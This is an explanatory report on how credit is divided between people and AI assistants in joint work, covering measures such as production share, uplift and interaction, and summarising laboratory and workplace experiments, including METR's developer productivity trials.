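# Attributing credit between humans and AI assistants in joint work

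## What it can mean to say the AI did part of the work

When a person and an AI system produce a joint output, such as a report, a computer program or a mathematical proof, attribution is the task of working out how much of it is due to each of them. This requires first choosing a measure of the output, such as a quality score, the hours it took, or whether the program ran. Researchers have tried many methods, and these can give very different numbers for the same work even when nobody has made a mistake. "How much of this did the AI do?" may be a question about who produced the parts, what would have happened without the AI, or how the partners should divide the credit for the joint result.

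The puzzle of how to divide credit for joint work is older than AI. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, use the writing of their own philosophy article as a test case. Suppose author A had the guiding idea and then did almost no work, B put in most of the hours but on references and tidying that anyone could have done, and C wrote most of the words. When asked who contributed most, they reply, "contributed more what?" Their opponents hold that causation comes in degrees, because blame and legal liability come in degrees and must depend on something that does too. Baron and colleagues answer that blame can depend directly on features such as negligence or the amount of pollution someone caused, without a single overall measure of causal contribution.

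That answer seems right, at least for practical purposes, because theories of causal degree disagree. If we measure contribution by necessity, oxygen contributes more to a forest fire than lightning does, since no fire starts without it, but lightning contributes more if we measure by sufficiency, since oxygen is always there and forests seldom burn. Even someone who believes in degrees of causation has to say which measure a percentage comes from.

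### One report, several numbers

In an invented case, an analyst and an AI assistant write a market report together, and a client scores it 80 out of 100. The AI typed 90% of the words. A report by the analyst alone would score 40, and one by the AI alone would score 60. If neither did anything, there would be no report, and the score would be 0.

The AI's production share is the fraction of the words, code, steps or decisions that came from it. Here it is 90% by words. Much of the measure's appeal is that anyone with the final text and a full log of the session can calculate it. But the figure depends on the unit. If the analyst chose the topic, the structure and most of the conclusions, the AI's share of the decisions might be 30%. Mathematicians have the same problem with proofs. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a set of considerations for AI use in information theory, describes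 a paper in which humans formulate a theorem and develop most of the proof while an AI establishes one lemma or overcomes a decisive obstacle. The AI's contribution fills few pages, but the proof may not exist without it. The paper recommends dropping labels such as "human-proved" and describing which components came from the humans and which from the AI.

Nor does a production share have any fixed relation to the score. Had the analyst dictated the whole report and the AI merely transcribed it, the AI would still have typed nearly every word, with no effect on quality at all. (It might have saved an afternoon, which is a reason to settle the measure first.)

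Finding the AI's effect requires a counterfactual baseline, which is what the analyst would have produced if the AI had not been available. Here the baseline is a report worth 40 points. Uplift compares the result with the AI to this baseline, either as a difference (40 points) or as a ratio (2). The difference can be zero, or negative if the AI leads the analyst astray.

The baseline is what the analyst would have done without the AI, including any other help they would have used. If they would have called a colleague and scored 55, the uplift is 25 points rather than 40. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, accordingly give people in the human-alone condition web search, documentation and the other tools they would normally have, so that the baseline is not artificially low. Outside invented examples, nobody observes the score without the AI, because the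 analyst who wrote the report with the AI cannot also have written it afresh without it. Researchers have to estimate that score from other people or other tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments that assign AI access at random, therefore recommends that every claim about an effect name the comparison, the population, the outcome and the period.

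The same framework avoids "uplift" as a primary label, partly because the word implies improvement and partly because organisations use it for different things. The UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to what bad actors could do with a model, while OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, has meant changes in performance from one model version to the next. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) sets a stricter condition: an algorithm achieves uplift only if it benefits everyone who uses it. An uplift figure in a headline is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

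### Why the losses do not add up

A partner's marginal contribution is how much the result changes when that partner joins whoever is already there. The analyst alone scores 40, and adding the AI raises the score to 80, so the AI's marginal contribution is 40 points. The AI alone scores 60, and adding the analyst raises the score to 80, so the analyst's marginal contribution is 20 points. The two contributions add up to 60 points, 20 fewer than the report's score.

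The missing 20 points come from work that either partner could have done. Both can look up market figures and draft a passable summary, so if one is removed, the other covers that part. Those points are lost only when both partners are removed, so they don't count toward the loss from removing either one alone.

Adding the solo scores gives the same gap in the other direction. The analyst's 40 and the AI's 60 sum to 100, but the pair scores only 80. The interaction is the joint score minus the sum of the solo scores, here 80 − (40 + 60) = −20. In general, let H be the person's solo score, A the AI's and J the joint score, where no work at all scores 0. The losses are J − H and J − A. Their sum, 2J − H − A, equals J plus the interaction, so the losses add up to the joint score only when the interaction is zero.

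| Case | Person alone | AI alone | Both | Loss without AI | Loss without person | Sum of losses | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners can partly replace each other | 40 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 60 | −20 |
| Partners work independently | 30 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 0 |
| Each is useless alone | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 | +80 |

The bottom row is the opposite of the analyst's case. Suppose the analyst has confidential data but cannot write a usable report, and the AI can write but has no data. Each alone scores 0, and together they score 80. Each can therefore truthfully claim that all 80 points depended on its contribution, and the two claims add up to 160, twice the actual score.

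In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Lewontin uses bricklaying to show when contributions can be measured separately. If two men each lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures their contributions fairly. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is absurd. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, nobody can say how much each contributed to a single event.

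A common way around this is to measure what share of the variation across many cases is associated with each cause. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question, and that the answer depends on the population studied. His objection also applies to work done with AI. If every analyst in a firm has the same AI, differences in access explain none of the variation in their scores, even though withdrawing the AI might halve every score.

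Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. Pearce and Greenland (2022) explain in *On the evolution of concepts* that statisticians often use "interaction" to mean a departure from whatever additivity their regression model assumes, which may be additivity of logarithms, but that the relevant departure for public-health and individual decisions is from a plain sum of effects. The definition above uses the plain sum.

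Vaccaro and colleagues' synergy ratio divides the joint score by the better of the two solo scores, which gives 80/60, or about 1.33, for the analyst's report. Researchers also use "complementarity" for a pair that outperforms both of its members. The analyst and the AI meet that definition even though their interaction is negative, meaning that their joint score is less than the sum of their solo scores.

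### Dividing the credit

Sometimes people want divided credit, meaning shares that add up to 100%. For example, a firm may have a fixed bonus pool, or a journalist may want to write that some percentage of an improvement was "due to AI". Dividing credit this way requires a decision beyond the four scores.

*Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025) shows how much credit can vary with that decision. Each cause gets its individual effect plus some share of whatever the causes produced jointly, and any split of the joint part is admissible. In the analyst's case, the individual effects are 60 for the AI and 40 for the analyst, and the joint part is −20. The AI gets 40 of the 80 points if the whole joint part is assigned to the AI, and 60 if it is assigned to the analyst, so the AI's divided credit lies anywhere from 50% to 75%. The 90% figure from the word count falls outside that range. The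 range is 0% to 100% when each partner is useless alone, and narrows to a single value when they work independently.

More data would not narrow these ranges, because Weitze derives them assuming that every counterfactual score is already known. The Shapley value, which averages a partner's marginal contribution over every order of joining, is one point inside the range, and Weitze treats it as one choice among many. Credit is harder to divide in real collaborations, where an AI's suggestion may prompt the analyst to run a calculation that raises the score. Both then have a reasonable claim to the gain, since the AI suggested the idea that led to the calculation and the analyst carried it out.

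Weitze also warns against using divided credit to make decisions, and the example supports this. A manager deciding whether to cancel the AI subscription should compare its price with the 40 points the firm would lose. The range from 50% to 75% doesn't help with that decision, and its width doesn't make the decision less clear.

### Responsibility and legal authorship

None of these quantities determines who is accountable for the work. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires an author to make a substantial contribution and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for accuracy, integrity and originality, so humans are responsible for everything they submit. An AI that wrote 90% of the words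 therefore cannot be listed as an author, and an analyst whose removal would lower the score by 20 points is still accountable for all 80. Better records of who contributed what would not change this. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on accountability, argues that such records can serve as evidence, but that responsibility for a harmful judgment depends on the obligations and norms of the setting.

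Copyright law applies another test. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright protects AI output only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements, and prompts alone are not enough. The test does not consider how good the output is or how much worse it would have been without the AI. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor the courts have set a clear threshold for how much human contribution is enough. In March 2026, a plaintiff who had used more than 600 prompts to refine an image still had a challenge pending.

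### Who asks, and what they need

Safety evaluators want to know whether a model makes a person more able to cause harm, for instance by helping a novice towards a biological weapon, so they need to measure uplift over a baseline of conventional tools. A model that recites dangerous facts may add little if a search engine supplies the same facts, and counting the steps the model wrote would miss that. The AI's solo score also matters because it helps show whether the person contributed anything or only relayed the model's output. When the person's baseline is zero, a difference in points is safer than a ratio, which has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign that someone has gained a wholly new capability.

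Employers mostly need marginal contributions, but they can't add them together. The firm loses 40 points if it drops the AI and 20 if it drops the analyst, but 80 if it drops both. Marginal contributions are harder to use for setting pay. The economists Alchian and Demsetz argued in 1972 that finding each team member's marginal product may cost so much that firms end up measuring effort instead. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams* separates that practical difficulty from a fundamental impossibility, which arises when there is synergy between the inputs. In the table, a firm that tried to pay each partner its full marginal contribution would have 20 points left over in the analyst's case. Where each partner is useless alone, it would need 160 points but have only 80.

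Authors, and the teachers, reviewers and editors who read their work, usually want a production share, though seldom one measured in words. They want to know whose idea it was and who made the choices. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) points out that instructors and reviewers currently have no way to see how much initiative an AI took, and that often the student who worked with it cannot tell either. Disclosure rules only partly help, since people cannot disclose an influence they never noticed. In Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?*, the computer scientist Christoph Riedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that restructures the argument while tidying up meeting notes, so that credit for the key ideas moves from one person to another. They call this "contribution dissolution". Even an exact word count of those notes would not help the person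 who lost credit.

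## Laboratory experiments that compare human alone, AI alone and both together

The scores for every combination of partners in the analyst's market report were known only because the example was invented. Laboratory experiments can estimate such scores by giving the same tasks to people alone, to the AI alone, and to people working with the AI, then marking all the answers the same way. In this three-arm design, the human-alone and AI-alone groups are called ablation arms because the experimenter has removed one partner from each. Experimenters usually choose at random who gets the AI, so the two groups of people should be alike on average.

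Let H, A and J be the average scores of people alone, the AI alone and both together. The uplift is J − H, and researchers call a positive uplift "human augmentation". If J − max(H, A) is positive, the pair scores higher than either people or the AI alone, which they call "human-AI synergy" and others call complementarity.

Comparing a human-AI pair with the human alone can rank experiments in the opposite order from comparing it with the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and the pair got 69%. In the other, people classified pictures of birds. They got 81% right alone, the AI got 73%, and the pair got 90%. The AI's help raised people's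 accuracy by 14 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds. But compared with the AI alone, the pair scored 4 points lower on the reviews and 17 points higher on the birds.

Many experiments test people with and without AI but don't test the AI alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for students without one. The model clearly helped, but the gap between the two scores (J − H) could be the same whether the students improved on the model's answers or copied them. If the law or a hospital's rules require a person to decide, that gap may be all anyone needs to know. Otherwise the AI-alone score matters too, because the AI could be used by itself.

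### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 three-arm experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on a common scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but did worse than the better partner working alone by g = 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

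The results depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. This fits the bird and hotel review experiments, but the pooled data don't test it. The type of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone on decisions, where they chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), and better when creating content (g = 0.19), although the figure for creation comes from only 34 results and the true gain could be zero.

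Measurement noise is another reason to expect a somewhat negative synergy figure. H and A are both estimates, and the higher of the two is more likely to be an overestimate, so using it as the baseline tends to understate synergy. This bias is largest when the partners score about the same and small when one is far ahead, as the AI was on the hotel reviews, so it probably doesn't explain most of the losses there.

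Those experiments mostly involved older AI that classified or predicted. The same three researchers have since built a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents find the papers, screen them and extract the numbers. As of October 2026, it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Almost all the papers are new, so this is a real replication of the pattern.

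The replication's evidence is much stronger for the first comparison than for the second. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, include an AI-alone score, and experimenters who test the AI alone may differ from those who don't. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to 0.20. Uplift was larger in smaller experiments, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage of the automated pipeline, and an auditing agent from another model family found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. Both checks are small, and the researchers call their own a sanity check.

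The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate sub-tasks to the person and the AI in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. In the newer analysis, dividing the labour was associated with larger gains on both comparisons. This finding is exploratory, since experiments that divide the labour may differ in other ways, but it makes sense because a person who checks every answer from a stronger AI has many chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

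### Medical advice

Some of the starkest gaps between a model alone and the same model with a user come from medicine. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic accuracy over conventional methods, even though the model alone outperformed the physicians. A wider review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that in studies comparing clinicians alone, a model alone and both together, clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone.

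Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, found a much larger gap among members of the public. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what condition might explain the symptoms and what the person should do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use any sources they normally would.

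When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, about 60 percentage points below the models alone, and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's, so using the models produced no uplift.

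Some of the gap arose because users left out symptoms, and some because a model mentioned a relevant condition but the user didn't include it in their final answer. The AI-alone arm also had an easier task, because it received a complete description written by someone else, whereas a person with a stomach ache has to decide which facts to type. The AI-alone score of 94.9% therefore measures the combined work of the model and the scenario's author, and an AI-alone arm nearly always contains some human work of this kind.

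### Who writes the prompt

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) examines how much that hidden work matters by turning 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, into conversations. In the main study, 650 paid online participants each answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so participants had to type each question to the chatbot themselves.

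The AI-alone arm used more than one prompting method. The letter-only method, common on public leaderboards, requires the model to reply with a single letter. The free-text method gives the model the question and the options without further instructions, lets it reply at any length, and then extracts its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o, where "both" means people who could consult the chatbot straight away. The last two columns subtract the better solo score from the pair's score.

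| Subject | Person alone | AI alone, letter only | AI alone, free text | Both | Both minus better (letter only) | Both minus better (free text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 | +14 | −7 |
| High school maths | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 | +21 | −15 |
| College maths | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 | +8 | −21 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 | −12 | −13 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 | −1 | +6 |

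On high school maths, people working with the model scored 21 points above the better of the two working alone when the model's solo test didn't let it write out its reasoning, and 15 points below when it did. Letting the model answer in free text seems the fairer comparison, because chatbot users get free text too. On that comparison, GPT-4o alone did better than the pair on everything except moral scenarios, where the differences are within the noise.

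Chang and colleagues then had a language model classify the conversations to see where the pairs went wrong. Only 34% resembled a benchmark test, in which the user restates the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. The researchers also looked at more than 300 conversations in which the pair failed on a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 trials. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of these. In the rest, it had given a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a related question or left out a number. So most of these failures came from what users typed rather than from users rejecting a right answer.

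The users' wording sometimes seems to have helped. On questions that GPT-4o alone almost never got right, users working with it occasionally succeeded, and in 49% of those successes the model had supplied the correct answer. Part of this is surely luck, since a model that is right one time in twenty will look well prompted if we examine only the conversations that succeeded.

GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank, from an average of 25 points when each model worked alone in free text to between 5 and 9 points when people used them. A buyer who compared only their solo scores would greatly overestimate how much the better model adds.

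### Separating two abilities

If the result depends on what users type, some people should get more out of an AI than others. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used the ChatBench data to estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with the AI (κ). Their model is a form of item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, which compares a person's ability with a question's difficulty:

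P(correct alone) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

P(correct with AI) = 1 / (1 + e^−(κ − β − γ))

Here β is how hard the question is for someone working alone, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when the AI is available. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right, and one more unit of ability raises this to 73%. Because many people answer each question, the model can estimate a user's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions they happened to get.

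The version with two abilities predicted unseen answers better than a version with one. The two abilities correlated at only 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, which made their solo ability easier to measure. People who did well alone tended to do well with the AI, but the ranking changed. In another model of the same data, extra solo ability was worth a little under half as much when the AI was present. Uplift therefore depends partly on who is tested, and a firm that tries out an AI on its keenest users may see less uplift among the rest.

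What makes someone good at working with an AI is less clear. Riedl and Weidmann had a language model rate users' prompts for signs that the users were thinking about what the AI knew or needed to be told. Higher ratings were associated with better results when users worked with the AI, but not reliably when they worked alone. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that this doesn't show that such thinking caused the better results, since a clear prompt could get a high rating and a good reply whatever the user was thinking.

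On average, people gained 16 points with Llama and 24 with GPT-4o. The paper calls these gains synergy, but they include answers that users took from the AI, so in this report's terms they are uplift. The paper also reports that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, which it puts at 71% correct. That figure matches the model's letter-only average in ChatBench. With free-text answers, GPT-4o alone averages about 87% on the same questions and outperforms people working with it, who average about 78%. People working with Llama still outperform Llama alone on the free-text measure, with roughly 69% for the pair, 64% for the model and 61% for people alone.

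The same problem weakens one of the paper's main tests, which found that people improved even on questions "the AI could not solve alone". The test sorts questions by the letter-only scores, so GPT-4o gets some of these questions right when it can write out its working. An analysis based on free-text scores provides better evidence and suggests a real but modest joint gain. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably have got wrong, pairs did 4.6 points better than they would have by following whichever partner was more accurate on that question (interval 0.9 to 8.1).

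### How much a partner left unused

When a human and an AI do disappointingly together, there may have been no room to do better, or they may have failed to use information that one of them had. The average scores for human alone, AI alone and both together can't distinguish these cases. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by working out how well an ideal decision-maker could have done with the same information.

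Let R(V) be the best average payoff that anyone could achieve after seeing the information V, if they knew how often each combination of signals and outcomes occurs. Let D be the person's own decisions. The value that the AI's predictions V could add to them is

R(D and V) − R(D).

Guo and colleagues illustrate their setup with the decision to carry an umbrella. Getting wet counts as a loss of 100, carrying an umbrella on a dry day as a loss of 50, and the other outcomes as zero. If it rains on half of all days and a person's guess is right 80% of the time on both rainy and dry days, the best policy is to follow the guess, which gives an average loss of 15. If the person also has an AI forecast that is equally accurate but makes its mistakes independently, the best policy is to follow the two when they agree and take the umbrella when they disagree. The average loss falls to 11, so the forecast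 is worth 4. If the AI made exactly the same mistakes as the person, its forecast would be worth nothing, despite being just as accurate.

One experiment tested whether people benefit more from an AI that has more to add to their own judgment. It asked 421 people to guess house prices, first alone and then with a prediction from one of two AIs of nearly equal accuracy. One AI had more to add because it used two features of the houses that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. It reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, against 5.96 for the other. This difference was in the predicted direction but tiny, given that the first AI had about twice as much to add. It widened to 6.94 against 5.31 when people also saw highlights marking where the AI's information went beyond their own, so people may need to be told where an AI has information they lack.

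Both AIs reduced errors by more than the formula's limit on what they could add. This is possible because the formula compares the AI with the best possible use of people's guesses, and people's actual guesses were worse than that. The limit applies to the final joint result, not to how much the AI improves on people's actual guesses.

In data on deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value available from the recorded information. People's judgments contained about 15% when they worked alone and about 30% when they had seen the AI's predictions, so even the assisted judgments lacked more than half of the predictions' value.

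The calculation requires a known payoff, known correct answers and enough cases to estimate how the signals are related. It also assumes that the AI's predictions are fixed. In a conversation, a good question can lead the AI to an answer it would not otherwise have given, and a bound computed from its solo answers would not account for that.

### Tools, order and the age of the results

Human-alone scores depend on which tools participants may use, much as AI-alone scores depend on the prompt. ChatBench told participants not to use outside tools, so its human-alone score of 41% on high school maths measures performance without search engines or other websites. Bean and colleagues let their control group use its normal sources and found no uplift from AI. The tasks differed, so this comparison proves little by itself, but ChatBench's baseline may well be too low. That risk matters most in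 safety trials, such as those that test whether a model helps novices with biology.

The order of the conditions can also distort the results. Everyone in ChatBench worked alone first and with the AI later, so practice could inflate the uplift and tiredness could hide some of it. Riedl and Weidmann checked for this using participants who had a second round alone before they got the AI. They found slight fatigue and no sign of learning, which suggests that the main estimates are a little too low. The house-price experiment is harder to interpret because everyone guessed the same houses twice and saw the AI's prediction before the second guess, so some of the improvement may come from thinking again. The comparison between the two AIs avoids this problem because both groups guessed twice.

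Even a well-run experiment goes out of date as models improve. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b date from 2024, and newer models are far stronger. The effect on J − H is hard to predict because so much depends on the users. The comparison with the better partner is even less stable, because a change in the AI's solo score is enough to change it. If a new model classified birds with 95% accuracy, the pair that scored 90% would no longer beat its best member, and people would have to improve on the new model's answers to restore the synergy. Reviews that accept only peer-reviewed papers, as both meta-analyses do, will tend to describe models that many people have stopped using. A less expensive experiment is to give people either the old model or the new one and compare the results. This measures what the upgrade adds, but not how well people would do without AI.

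### Averages and single answers

A three-arm experiment measures an average effect for certain people on certain tasks, so it needs enough people and enough tasks. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people received an AI's advice but couldn't converse with it. On 20 logical-reasoning questions, people scored 58%, the AI 65% and the pair 69%. If those questions are treated as a sample of all the similar ones that could have appeared, the interval for the pair's advantage over the AI runs from −2.1 to 9.9 points. The experiment had over a thousand participants across its three tasks, but 20 questions are too few to show whether pairs beat the AI at logical reasoning in general.

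Average scores also don't show how many individual answers changed. Suppose people get 50 of 100 questions right alone and 70 right with an AI. The AI may have turned 20 wrong answers right and no right answers wrong, or turned 50 wrong answers right and 30 right answers wrong. Any combination in between with a net gain of 20 gives the same averages.

ChatBench provides better evidence about individual answers, because half of its participants answered each question themselves before consulting the chatbot. After they consulted it, 54% of their wrong answers became right and 10% of their right answers became wrong. Each first answer is a fair indication of what the person would have submitted without the AI, though a second look alone might have changed some of them.

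That still doesn't settle who deserves the credit. If a user's rewording leads GPT-4o to a correct solution that it almost never produces from the original wording, both the user and GPT-4o have a claim to the credit. So did the analyst and the AI when the AI's suggestion prompted a useful calculation. Testing more participants would show how often this happens, but not how to split the ten cents.

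## Workplace trials that give AI to some workers or tasks and not others

Workplace trials, also called field experiments, measure uplift on real jobs. Workers keep their usual colleagues, deadlines and tools, and access to AI is assigned at random. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, people mostly answer questions that someone else wrote, on subjects they may never encounter at work. Workplace trials usually don't test the AI alone, so they can't show whether workers using AI did better than the AI would have by itself.

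### Randomising tasks or workers

In a task-randomised trial, workers list the tasks they intend to do, and researchers randomly decide for each task whether they may use AI. Because the same people work both with and without AI, differences in skill largely cancel out, and a small group can be enough. The trial measures the average effect of allowing AI on tasks people had already chosen, but not any effect AI has on which tasks they choose.

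A worker-randomised trial gives AI to some people for weeks or months and compares their output with everyone else's. This picks up changes in what people work on and how skilled they become. But workers differ so much that the estimates are noisy even with hundreds of participants.

Colleagues also affect one another. If a programmer with AI finishes early and helps a teammate in the control group, the teammate's output rises too and the trial understates the uplift. Researchers can reduce this problem by putting whole teams in the same condition. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) describes a trial that a large technology firm ran on its sales and support staff in 2024 and 2025. The firm also separated customers so that no customer spoke to both staff with the AI tools and staff without them.

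### METR's first developer trial

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a task-randomised trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects, whose code is public. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

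Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. On those tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. Because the list was fixed in advance, using AI to split the same work into more pieces could not inflate the results, as it can in trials that count finished tasks.

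The researchers measured the change in time as

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for that.

Before the tasks were randomised, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts one of 38%. AI made the developers slower, but after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

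The measured slowdown is based on times the developers themselves reported for each task, so their own records contradicted their overall impression. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI changed the time a task took. That mistake is easy to make when nobody does the same task both with and without AI, and it is a reason for caution about surveys such as METR's (2026), in which people estimate how much AI adds to their work.

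The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Of 21 possible causes of the slowdown, the researchers found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of information about unwritten conventions. They describe this part of the analysis as speculative because 246 tasks are too few to divide into many subgroups.

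Developers also wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour with AI, so they may sometimes have taken on bigger tasks than they had listed. This probably doesn't explain the slowdown, because developers who reported that their tasks had grown slowed down less than the others.

Becker and colleagues caution that the slowdown may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code, where experts have less of an advantage. The AI models tested are also long out of date. The trial's more lasting result is probably the gap of almost 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what the researchers measured.

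### Why METR distrusted its second trial

In August 2025, METR began a second trial in which 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. It used the same method but paid developers $50 an hour. By then many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision.

METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and new developers' time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither interval rules out a slowdown. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing from it.

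Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Developers who dislike working without AI probably gain more from it than those who don't mind, so their absence makes the measured speed-up too small. The lower pay probably drove more of them away.

Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had also withheld some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer didn't submit tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks also makes the speed-up look too small, and the effect can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six would take nine and a half hours each and four would take four hours each,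 saving 27 of the 100 hours. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the measured saving will be 5%.

Other developers submitted tasks but didn't finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon tasks that are going slowly, the no-AI tasks left in the data are those that went unusually well, so the speed-up again looks too small. Abandoning tasks for unrelated reasons would only make the estimate less precise.

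Recording time also became harder, because developers often started an agent on one task and worked on something else while it ran. Developers can make AI look slower than it is by logging the whole wait as time spent on the first task, or faster by logging only the time spent typing the prompt and forgetting later interruptions to check on the agent.

Finally, some developers said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, and that agents had changed the kinds of task they attempted. Comparing completion times understates the benefit of AI if it led developers to write more tests, and overstates the benefit if it led them to accept worse code. A developer who switches to tasks that suit AI may also save many hours on those tasks without producing work that is worth much more than before.

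METR judges that the missing people and tasks matter most, so the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. How much larger is hard to say. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the public data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The overall figure rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speed-up and offers this as a rough exercise rather than a correction. It can't serve as a correction because the tasks people submitted may include nothing comparable to a task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

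Each remedy that METR is considering has a drawback. Higher pay and shorter trials might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop them from withholding individual tasks, but might drive away even more of those who rely on AI. Assigning everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to include. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind at a robotics firm, where each developer worked on set tasks for one day with an agent and one day without. The firm's team lead set the time limits, and the tasks on the two days were similar but not identical, so nobody could reuse a solution. Such a trial measures the effect on the tasks the researchers picked, which may not be the ones people would use AI for. Other researchers drop the no-AI condition, ask how long the work would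 have taken without AI, and use the answer to calculate a time savings factor.

### Customer support and coding assistants

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), an influential study, covered 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times, though not at random. The assistant was based on GPT-3, a model from 2020, and suggested replies while agents chatted with customers.

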